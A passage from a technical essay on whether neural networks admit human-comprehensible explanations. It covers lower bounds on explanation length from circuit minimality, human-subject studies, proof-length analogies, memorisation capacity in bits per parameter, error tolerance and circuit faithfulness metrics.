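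That bound is trivial, but ten blocking sets with no nodes in common would prove that every sufficient circuit has at least ten nodes, without examining the circuits themselves. Hadad and colleagues computed such bounds from blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the size of the circuit they had already found equalled the bound, which proves that the circuit was a minimum.

The method requires that a sufficient circuit stays sufficient when components are added. This holds in the five-node network, where every contribution is positive, but not in the example with two copies of $x_1$. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds under a stricter test, in which the circuit must also tolerate a wide range of activations in the components outside it. When it holds, removing components one at a time also yields a subset-minimal circuit. In principle, a sceptic could use blocking sets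 to prove that a language model has no small circuit for some behaviour, but current verifiers can't handle models of that size.

### Proving that a model is needlessly complex

A network can look complicated because it is, or because nobody has shown which parts are unnecessary. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when you can delete one of a model's inputs, rather than one of its internal components, without changing any decision.

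Deciding whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete if the model is given as a compact program. The proof uses a model whose inputs are a switch and the variables of a logical formula. When the switch is off, the model always ranks "accept" above "reject". When it is on, the model does so only if the formula is true, and otherwise ranks the two equally. The switch is therefore unnecessary exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and no known method checks that efficiently for all formulas.

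Simas also audited a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. When $D$ was 510 held-out images, the smallest explanation that recovered every prediction used 11 blocks, and five different sets of 11 worked. When he expanded $D$ to all $4^{16}$ combinations of block values, about 4.3 billion, the smallest explanation used 15 blocks, and only one set of 15 worked.

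The decision tree has 121 leaves, each covering a simple region of inputs, so comparing leaves that give different predictions was enough, without running the model 4.3 billion times. A neural network doesn't come with such a list of regions. Whoever padded the toy transformer with a billion idle parameters can explain it easily, but someone who receives only the weights may have no efficient way to prove that the padding does nothing.

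## Human comprehensibility as a bound on size or effort

A person may or may not be able to follow an explanation with 15 image blocks or a circuit with 20 components. In the template, $k$ is the limit on what a person can follow, so a sceptic who wants to prove that no human could follow a network has to justify a value for $k$.

The bound $k$ must be large enough that no explanation larger than $k$ is comprehensible. A proof that every accurate explanation is larger than $k$ then shows that no accurate explanation is comprehensible, and the sceptic never has to define comprehension. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* uses shortness in this way.

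Being short doesn't make something comprehensible. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, and one with five states and two symbols has a rule table of only ten entries. One such machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and mathematicians didn't prove until 2024 that this is the longest run of any machine of that size that eventually stops.

So $k$ has to be a ceiling on what people can understand. Most interpretability research instead looks for a size at which ordinary readers do well, and its numbers are usually far too low to serve as a ceiling.

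### Bits and graph size

Anything someone can write down has a length in bits, which makes bits the easiest unit for a theorem. To relate bits to human capacity, Suzuki and Wang start from the average reading speed, which comes to about 4 billion bits a year for someone who reads day and night. They also cite the record for memorising pi, which is 70,000 digits.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One kilobyte of text, about a paragraph | 8 thousand |
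| The record for memorising pi | 233 thousand |
| A year of non-stop reading | 4 billion |
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits each | 56 billion |
| Eighty years of non-stop reading | 320 billion |
| Weights of the largest Llama 2 at 16 bits each | 1.1 trillion |

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people can't read through or memorise even a small model's weights. But a lifetime of reading is a safer ceiling than a year, and it is more than enough time to read the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model. If $k$ is set at 320 billion bits, the list of weights falls under the limit, so the theorem is false for that model. A 100,000-word textbook takes up between 4 and 5 million bits, so it counts as incomprehensible if $k$ is 233,000 bits. These two values of $k$ differ by a factor of more than a million, and neither reading speed nor memory for digits gives a reason to choose any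 particular value between them.

Circuit researchers tend to count nodes and edges instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the number of entities in an explanation its parsimony, and warn that it is often unclear what counts as an entity. The count also treats a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one. If an explanation is drawn as a graph with 20 nodes and 40 edges, listing which nodes each edge connects takes only about 350 bits. Almost everything the reader has to understand is in the labels, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6", and the count ignores their meaning.

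### Time to work through the model

A theorem could limit the effort needed to follow an explanation instead of the explanation's length. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have a million leaves, but each prediction needs only 20 answers.

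For an ordinary transformer, size and effort are closely related because the model uses nearly every weight to process every token. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. A person doing one per second would need about 4,400 years to process a single token. A limit on simulation time therefore rules out the weights as an explanation much more convincingly than a limit on reading does.

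The cut-off is still arbitrary. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the range to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since six orders of magnitude separate a minute from about two years. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes that a person of normal cognition can simulate at most a linear regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two levels and four leaves. This ceiling is much too low, because people can work through the longer calculations in a tax return.

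A more basic objection is that people can understand some algorithms without being able to carry them out in reasonable time. Sorting a million names takes around 20 million comparisons, which would keep a person busy for most of a year, but a child can understand how the sorting works. Simulation time therefore fails the one condition that $k$ has to meet, and a theorem that used it might exclude explanations that anyone could follow.

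### Memory span and Boolean complexity

The numbers from psychology are smaller. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four. An item can be complicated if the person already treats it as a unit. For example, most people see the letters CIAFBINSA as nine items until they notice the abbreviations CIA, FBI and NSA, which reduce the count to three.

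A limit of four or seven items on the total size of an explanation would exclude nearly everything people know. If each idea unpacks into four smaller ones, ten levels of unpacking reach more than a million details, but the reader never has to think about more than four at once. Programmers rely on this when they name a subroutine and stop thinking about its contents.

A limit on the number of items a reader needs at each step doesn't exclude any computation by itself, because any computation on bits can be broken into steps with two inputs each. The limit matters only if each intermediate result must also mean something to the reader. The theorem would then have to show that the network has no decomposition into meaningful parts, which is a claim about the network that facts about human memory can't establish.

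Boolean complexity comes closer to measuring how hard an idea is. It is the number of times variables appear in the shortest formula for a concept that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Suppose every object is black or white, a triangle or a circle, and large or small. The concept "black" has complexity 1. "Black and triangular, or white and circular" has complexity 4. "Having an odd number of the properties black, triangular and large" has complexity 10. Jacob Feldman reported in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) that people found concepts with higher Boolean complexity harder to learn from examples.

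This connects description length to human difficulty, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the length people can understand, because Feldman's concepts involved only three or four features. The measured complexity also depends on which logical operations the formulas may use. If "exclusive or" is allowed, the complexity of the last concept drops from 10 to 3, although the concept is no easier to learn from examples. And someone who is told the rule about odd numbers, rather than having to learn it from examples, can apply it at once.

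*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) fits a measure of interpretability to people's survey answers, so it doesn't need to choose a vocabulary in advance. Respondents were asked to pick the output of a mathematical formula and to say how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The measure can rank formulas like those in the survey, but it can't be used to determine the size at which everyone would fail.

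### Experiments on people

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, timed people as they used explanations of different sizes. Each explanation was a list of rules for predicting which foods an alien would like or which medicines it needed, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from 367, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions.

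People took about one second longer to answer correctly when the list had an extra line, about two seconds longer when each rule's output had an extra term, and about six seconds longer when there was a new concept. Repeating the same conditions in more rules made no clear difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Questions about a changed fact, the closest to predicting an intervention, took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions in the experiment on length, and people got more of them wrong.

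These results measure how much extra complexity slows people down, but they don't show where people reach their limit. At one second a line, an explanation of 10,000 lines would take less than three hours, but the longest lists tested had only ten lines, too few to extend the trend that far. Excluding people who failed the practice questions also removed those most likely to struggle.

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the list defined a concept by name than when it spelled the concept out inside the rules. This may be only weak evidence against named subroutines, because each question was about a different alien. Participants therefore had little chance to benefit from learning a name, whereas a programmer who learns what "sort" means can use the word for decades.

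Extra information about a model can also make people worse at predicting its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave the same result.

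Seeing a formula also made people less likely to correct the model when it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. This effect almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when a note pointed out the strange layout, so the likely cause was information overload.

The experiments measured laypeople's quick estimates, which matter to someone designing software for house buyers but have little bearing on what a determined expert could understand. An accountant could evaluate the eight-feature formula exactly in a few minutes, so the results don't show that eight terms are too many for a human.

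A newer study shows that a short, accurate explanation does not guarantee that people can predict an AI's answers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people charts of data over time and highlighted the stretch that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify each one. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new charts. The highlighting overlapped the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even when the highlighting was completely correct, only some participants did much better than chance.

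When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI was using, some of the people who had predicted well described the wrong one, so predicting well doesn't prove understanding either. Verbal explanations have similar problems. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that a language model's account of its own answer could help people predict its next answer if the account included a criterion the model actually applied, but that persuasive accounts irrelevant to the next question could distract them.

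### What the reader already knows

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each of 1,250 participants looked at a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants averaged 85% accuracy for algorithms that ranked posts by a single, familiar concept that people apply in much the same way. They averaged 54% for all the others, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

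One of the predictable algorithms asked GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate the quality of the writing, while one of the unpredictable ones measured the share of punctuation marks that were commas. Ranking the two by Kolmogorov complexity would wrongly make the comma algorithm the more predictable one, because it takes one line of code and GPT-4o is enormous.

The comma rule was hard to discover, but anyone who heard it could apply it. Participants who had completely worked out their algorithm's rule were right 97.5% of the time. "It ranks posts by writing quality" describes what the algorithm does, but not how GPT-4o judges quality. So the experiment shows that a description can be short for a person because the person's own brain does the difficult part, but it doesn't show that people can understand a large model's mechanisms.

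Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this in a measure they call conciseness, the length of an explanation given a background theory. Write $|E|_B$ for the length of the shortest explanation for a reader who already knows $B$, and $|E|$ for the shortest one for a reader who knows nothing relevant. Since the second reader could learn $B$ first, then apart from a small overhead,

$$|E|_B \ge |E| - |B|.$$

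Suppose a theorem shows that $|E|$ is at least 10 million bits. A reader who already has 9.9 million bits of relevant knowledge might need only another 100,000. Someone who knows trigonometry can follow the explanation of modular addition in terms of Fourier transforms from a paragraph, but someone who doesn't would need a textbook. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for a human reader that constant can be as large as everything taught in a mathematics degree.

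A theorem about what humans can understand therefore has to cover everything a person could learn beforehand. This raises $k$ back towards the amount a person can read in a lifetime, and the weights of small models already fit within that amount.

Tools and assistants raise the limit again, because a person with a searchable explanation doesn't have to read all of it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that software increasingly finds the components that matter for a behaviour, but that working out what those components do still largely requires people. It tests whether AI agents can do this second step, using transformers whose correct explanations are known. If such agents become reliable, a person might learn the overall plan of a mechanism and ask about the details only when needed. The sceptic would then have to decide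 whether $k$ limits the plan, the answers the person reads, or everything the assistant might have to consult.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians have faced this choice since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof shows that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one arrangement from a fixed list, and that no smallest counterexample can contain any of them. The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and Appel and Haken needed a computer to check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could read and check all of it.

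You can understand why the four-colour proof works without checking its cases. An explanation of a transformer could likewise combine a short strategy with a long list that only a computer checks. If the bound $k$ covers the list, an impossibility theorem might rule out such an explanation, but the same bound would also rule out the four-colour proof. If $k$ covers only the strategy, the theorem would be more interesting and much harder to prove.

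Lists can also shrink. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof of the four-colour theorem with only 633 arrangements. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shrank much more in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The version he released on November 20 had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version with only 76,000 lines followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own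 computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

At one minute a line without breaks, the first version would take 32 years to read and the second 53 days. Anyone who had inferred from the first version that every proof of the Riemann hypothesis must be millions of lines long would have been proved wrong within a week. The length of a known proof, including the second version's 76,000 lines, is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Similarly, a model's weights are one known account of what it computes, so their size is only an upper limit on the size of the shortest account.

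However, some fairly short theorems have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read. This is because in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, no computable formula can use the length of a theorem to give a maximum length for its shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to the maximum, and logicians have shown that no computer can decide this for all statements. The argument doesn't show which theorems these are, so it has the same weakness as the counting argument about networks.

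### Whether large models fit under the bound

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think large models probably won't compress enough for people to understand them. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of weak interactions. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, engineers could presumably make the model much smaller and more efficient. They also warn that compression loses unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

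The claim about the kilobyte is almost certainly right, but a kilobyte is a very low value for $k$. Nobody could describe the tax code or a modern processor in a paragraph either, and some people understand those quite well. The argument about efficiency is also weaker than it looks. "It ranks posts by writing quality" is a short description for a person who can already recognise good writing, but a computer still needs something like GPT-4o to do the ranking. A causal explanation whose variables are familiar concepts could be short for the same reason, even if the model can't be made any smaller.

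Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying AI systems through patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules. Causal abstraction permits explanations at that level, so their objection applies mainly to explanations built from individual neurons and circuits. It would support an impossibility theorem only if the higher-level patterns also failed to give short, accurate causal accounts, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are optimistic about those patterns.

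Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both assume that people have enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a danger in alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but can't be translated into human terms by anyone. Unfamiliar concepts that a person could learn with effort don't count as alien.

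The principle is presented without argument, as a conjecture for others to formalise and prove. The main analogy is with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But a person with enough paper could simulate a transformer by hand, at 4,400 years per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, and learn almost nothing about why it works. Being able to simulate something is therefore weak evidence of being able to understand it. The conjecture may also become impossible to refute, because the complexity class has no definition yet. If people failed to understand some network, a defender could say that it belonged to a different class.

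Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a model can be explained in a paragraph that fits in short-term memory, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi are talking about what people could learn with years of study and good tools. They could both be right about the same model. To refute even the weak principle, a theorem would have to rule out explanations long enough to fill a shelf of textbooks, for readers who had already studied the subject.

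## How much a model has stored, and what that implies for explanation length

Some networks have no exact explanation short enough to fit on a shelf of textbooks, and a counting argument proves this without relying on unproved assumptions. Rao's limit is that there are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ explanations of $k$ bits or fewer. If a family of networks can compute more functions than that, some of its members have no exact explanation that short.

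### Counting tables

Different weights can compute the same function, so the number of possible weight settings is too high a count. (If you swap two neurons together with all their connections, every output stays the same.) It is easier to count the tables of facts that a family can store. Suppose its networks can store any table that gives each of $F$ keys one of $V$ values. There are $V^F$ such tables, and networks that store different tables need different explanations. So at least one network needs an exact explanation of about

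$$\log_2 V^F = F \log_2 V$$

bits. In fact nearly all of them do. If the table gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 20 names, there are 1,048,576 tables but only 65,535 explanations of 15 bits or fewer, so at least 93% of the tables have no explanation that short. For tables of any size, fewer than one in a thousand has an explanation more than 10 bits shorter than $F \log_2 V$. But a table that says yes to every name has a very short explanation, and counting can't tell us whether a given network stores a table like that.

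This argument applies to other models as well as transformers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for any model family with a constant number of bits per parameter, including decision trees and recurrent networks.

Some results seem to beat the bound because they count parameters instead of bits. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a transformer can memorise $N$ facts with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters. A million yes-or-no facts would then need about a thousand parameters, each of which would have to hold about a thousand bits.

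### Filling a network with random facts

The argument applies to trained networks only if it assumes a probability distribution over them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that no bound is possible for one fixed dataset, because someone could build that dataset into the architecture. If researchers choose the architecture first and then train it on randomly drawn facts, the bound holds for almost every dataset.

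Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. These take 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They turned the facts into English sentences and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. They measured how much probability the models gave to the correct names and attributes, and from that calculated how many bits each model must hold. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with 100 million parameters can therefore remember nearly four million of these people.

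In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 704 bits. They increased the number of strings until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They regard these figures as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights.

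Their definition of memorisation gives a bound on explanations directly. Suppose the strings contain $H$ bits in total, and the trained model's probabilities allow someone to encode them in $L$ bits. Morris and colleagues say that the model has memorised $H - L$ bits. Random strings almost never compress by more than a few bits, so the coding argument of Suzuki and Wang, applied to the whole dataset at once, shows that any exact explanation $E$ satisfies, apart from a small constant,

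$$|E| \ge H - L.$$

Every bit that the experimenters measure is a bit that an exact explanation has to contain.

Other measurements vary, but most are close to 2 or 3 bits:

- *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random pairings of numbers.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds at least 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of extra weights added to a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.
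- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only 0.785 on random labels, with small models and a different training procedure.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched much harder for good training settings and got 2.04 to 2.19 on their larger datasets.

Basareh and colleagues' main result counts only the parameters outside the embedding table, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of about 2 bits per parameter, which counts them all. One of their transformers memorised 49,920 random facts, about 700,000 bits, with 4,617 parameters in its attention and MLP layers. That would be 150 bits per parameter, far more than the 16 or 32 bits a computer normally uses to store one, but 99% of the model's parameters were in the embedding table, which holds a separate vector for every entity.

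The rate doesn't seem to depend much on the transformer design either. Allen-Zhu and Li got about 2 bits per parameter from three architectures, and still got that rate after removing every MLP layer. Morris and colleagues cite work from as early as 1965 showing that single-layer perceptrons, a much simpler kind of network, can also store up to 2 bits per parameter.

### A model with one billion parameters

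At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At 2 bits it can store 250 megabytes. Its weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. So if someone filled the model with random strings, an exact explanation could not be much less than a quarter of the size of the weights. (One that may make mistakes can be shorter.)

The figure of 3.6 billion bits is an extrapolation, since the models Morris and colleagues filled were at least 50 times smaller. It also doesn't exceed every plausible value of $k$, because a person could read that many bits in about eleven months without sleep. A model would need around 89 billion parameters to hold more than someone could read at that pace in eighty years.

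A model trained on ordinary text may contain much less incompressible information than this. When Morris and colleagues switched to web text, their models memorised individual passages until the data outgrew their capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training set no more often than unseen ones.

Song and Ye's experiments on modular division also show that a network's capacity can exceed what it has stored. For the prime 113, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate requires a network with 55,000 parameters. Slightly smaller networks got nearly all the training answers right, and nearly all the answers they hadn't been trained on. These networks had evidently learned something more compact than a list of answers, so their capacity in bits gives no lower bound on the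 length of an explanation.

Large language models seem to use a lot of their capacity for facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,311 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year an institution was founded. Among 93 open models, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, even though Li cites an estimate that general capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li interprets this to mean that developers can compress skills such as reasoning and parsing, but not facts.

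That is plausible, and it suggests that much of the incompressible part of a language model is a table of facts, but it doesn't show how large the table is. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so even a perfect score on 1,311 such questions would demonstrate only about 12,000 bits of stored information. Unlike random facts, real ones have already been written down. An explanation that may refer to an encyclopedia can cite its list of founding years and record which ones the model gets wrong. If the model is usually right, that takes much less than 9 bits per fact.

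### The table and the mechanism that reads it

A large table can have a very simple mechanism. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula that writes any table of facts into the weights of an MLP without training. If fact $i$ links a key vector $k_i$ to a value vector $v_i$, the MLP's output for an input $z$ is approximately

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot z)^2.$$

Suppose $z$ is the vector for France. Its dot product is about 1 with the key for France and close to 0 with unrelated keys, so the sum is close to the value for Paris. The small contributions from other facts are called cross-talk, and the MLP gives the right answer as long as they don't add up to more than the signal. With suitably spread-out vectors, the number of parameters grows with the number of facts about as slowly as the counting bound allows. So an explanation of this MLP may take hundreds of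 megabytes, but everything apart from the table fits in a paragraph.

Nobody has shown that trained MLPs work this way. They store the same facts with 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than Garcia and colleagues' best formula, so they may use a less tidy method. Garcia and colleagues also prove that nearly any MLP of this general type can be rewritten as a similar sum over examples, so rewriting a trained MLP this way would not show that it looks up facts.

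They also separated the table from the rest of a transformer in an experiment. They trained a one-layer transformer to name each book's author, using an MLP that already stored the answers. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different authors for up to 10% of the books. The transformer gave the new authors for those books, kept the old ones for the rest and handled rephrased prompts, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure. The best existing method for editing facts scored 0.550. The swap made the model only about 2% worse, by a standard measure, at predicting words unrelated to the facts. However, they had designed this transformer around a replaceable table. A language model's training doesn't require it to keep facts in one place, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLPs stored them somewhere else.

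A librarian can understand a catalogue program without memorizing its million entries. The program looks up a title and displays the shelf number stored next to it. If someone changes that number, the program will display the new one, and the results for other books will stay the same. This causal explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes, but finding a particular shelf number still requires consulting the catalogue.

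An impossibility theorem has to specify whether $k$, its limit on explanation length, covers the table of stored facts. The same question arises for the list of cases in the four-colour proof. If $k$ covers the table, the theorem will also be true of a library catalogue. If it doesn't, the counting argument no longer helps the sceptic, because that argument sets a minimum only for the combined length of the mechanism and the table.

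Leaving every table out of an explanation's length would be too generous, because someone could call the full list of weights a table. One reasonable rule is to leave out a table only if a person can change an entry and predict, without running the model, which answers will change. This rule would leave out a catalogue but still count a list of weights. It would also have to limit the table's size, since otherwise a table with a reply to every possible prompt would qualify.

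### Whole models and single behaviours

The bound of 450 megabytes applies to an explanation of everything the model does. Explaining one behaviour requires only the part of the table that the behaviour uses. For example, explaining how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas requires only two facts from the table.

Each behaviour could have a short explanation even though the whole model has none, just as anyone can read any article in an encyclopedia but nobody can remember all of them. A sceptic who says that a transformer's outputs can never be explained seems to be talking about single outputs, and the counting argument doesn't support that claim.

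Size also doesn't account for the best-known failure to explain how a language model recalls facts. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, but couldn't explain how those layers work. The answers for all 1,500 athletes take about 2,400 bits (300 bytes) to store, not counting the list of names.

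The team argues that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Nothing that athletes have in common determines their sport, so a neuron inside the lookup might respond with 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron Judge and so on, with no simpler description. On this view, the only available explanation is the table itself. (They accept that most real cases are mixed. To form English plurals, for example, you can add "s" and memorise exceptions such as "children".)

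If they are right, the table fully describes which sport the model gives for each name, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing one of the 50,000 neurons. In causal abstraction, the table is the trivial model, whose only variable holds the whole answer. An impossibility theorem has to exclude the trivial model, so this lookup would be inexplicable under the theorem, even though the table would fit on a few dozen pages.

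## Error tolerance and the choice of inputs

The table of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits only if every entry must be right. If an explanation may give the wrong sport for one athlete in ten, about 1,520 bits are enough (assuming that the three sports are equally common and have no pattern). A lower bound on the length of an explanation therefore depends on ε, the error tolerance. It also depends on D, the set of inputs and interventions used to count the errors.

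### How many bits an error tolerance saves

The calculation is simpler for yes-or-no answers. Suppose a function gives a random yes or no to each of $N$ inputs. If the inputs are strings of $n$ binary digits, then $N = 2^n$, so ten digits give 1,024 inputs. There are $2^N$ such functions, so by the same counting argument as for tables of facts, an exact explanation of nearly any one of them takes about $N$ bits.

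Now let the explanation be wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. Each explanation then fits every function that differs from it on at most $\delta N$ inputs. For $\delta$ up to one half, there are about $2^{N H(\delta)}$ of these, where

$$H(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$$

is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at $\delta = 0$ to 1 at $\delta = 1/2$. Covering all $2^N$ functions with groups of that size takes at least $2^{N(1-H(\delta))}$ explanations, so nearly every function needs about

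$$N\,(1 - H(\delta))$$

bits. This many bits are also enough, apart from a small overhead. A short program can search for a list of explanations that covers every function, and you then need to give only a position in that list.

| Wrong answers allowed | Bits needed for 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 5% | 731 |
| 11% | 512 |
| 25% | 193 |
| 50% | 0 |

For random functions, an error tolerance makes the explanation smaller, but it is still large. If a model with one billion parameters had stored 3.6 billion random yes-or-no facts, an exact explanation would take 450 megabytes. Allowing 5% of the facts to be wrong would reduce that to 321 megabytes, and allowing 11% would reduce it to 225.

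A small tolerance can make a much bigger difference if the function has some structure. Suppose a simple rule gives the right answer on 973 of the 1,024 inputs, and the answers to the other 51 are random. An exact explanation needs 51 bits on top of the rule. But an explanation that outputs "no" for all 51 gets only about 26 of them wrong, or 2.5% of the total, so the rule is enough at a tolerance of 5%. The effect of ε therefore depends on whether the incompressible part of a network's behaviour is spread across its inputs or confined to a few of them.

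### Rao's theorem on random functions

Rao states a theorem about the same random functions, but its limit on explanation length is far too high. He claims that, for nearly every such function, all explanations of up to about $N - n$ bits are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, that limit would be about 1,014 bits, whereas the entropy calculation gives 193.

An easy counterexample is an explanation that stores the correct answers to the first 60% of the inputs and answers no to the rest. About half of the remaining answers will be wrong, which is about 20% of the total. This explanation takes $0.6N$ bits plus a short program whose length hardly grows with $N$, so for large $N$ it is well within the length for which Rao claims an error of at least 25%.

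His mistake is in the last step of the proof. He correctly shows that any one explanation has a probability of at most $e^{-N/8}$, or about $2^{-0.18N}$, of being right on three quarters of the inputs. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of at most $k$ bits, so the probability that any of them does this well is less than

$$2^{k+1} \cdot 2^{-0.18N}.$$

This is tiny if $k$ is well below $0.18N$. With Rao's substitution $k = N - n$, the product is about $2^{0.82N - n}$, which is far greater than 1 and so gives no limit on a probability. Rao argues, incorrectly, that the second factor shrinks fast enough to outweigh the first.

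The theorem is correct for explanations of up to about $0.18N$ bits. The inequality in the proof is slightly loose, and the exact threshold of $0.19N$ comes from rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which Rao uses later in the same work. The large error he proves for random functions therefore applies only to explanations less than a fifth as long as the full table of answers.

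### What counts as an error

Language models output probabilities, and there are several ways to measure how far an explanation's probabilities are from the model's. For example, a model might give "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, while the explanation gives them 55% and 45%.

- If only the top answer counts, the explanation makes no error.
- The logit difference is the gap between the two answers' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. It is 2.2 for the model and 0.2 for the explanation, so the explanation recovers only 9% of it.
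- The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions. Here it is 0.42 bits, and it would be 0 for a perfect match.

An impossibility theorem with a tolerance of 5% could be false under the first measure and true under the second.

People who study circuits usually measure error by replacing the activations outside the circuit and checking how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers replace the activations. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

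Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when they replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that mention three different people. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections between components instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. The median fell when they took the replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average, and when they replaced values at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

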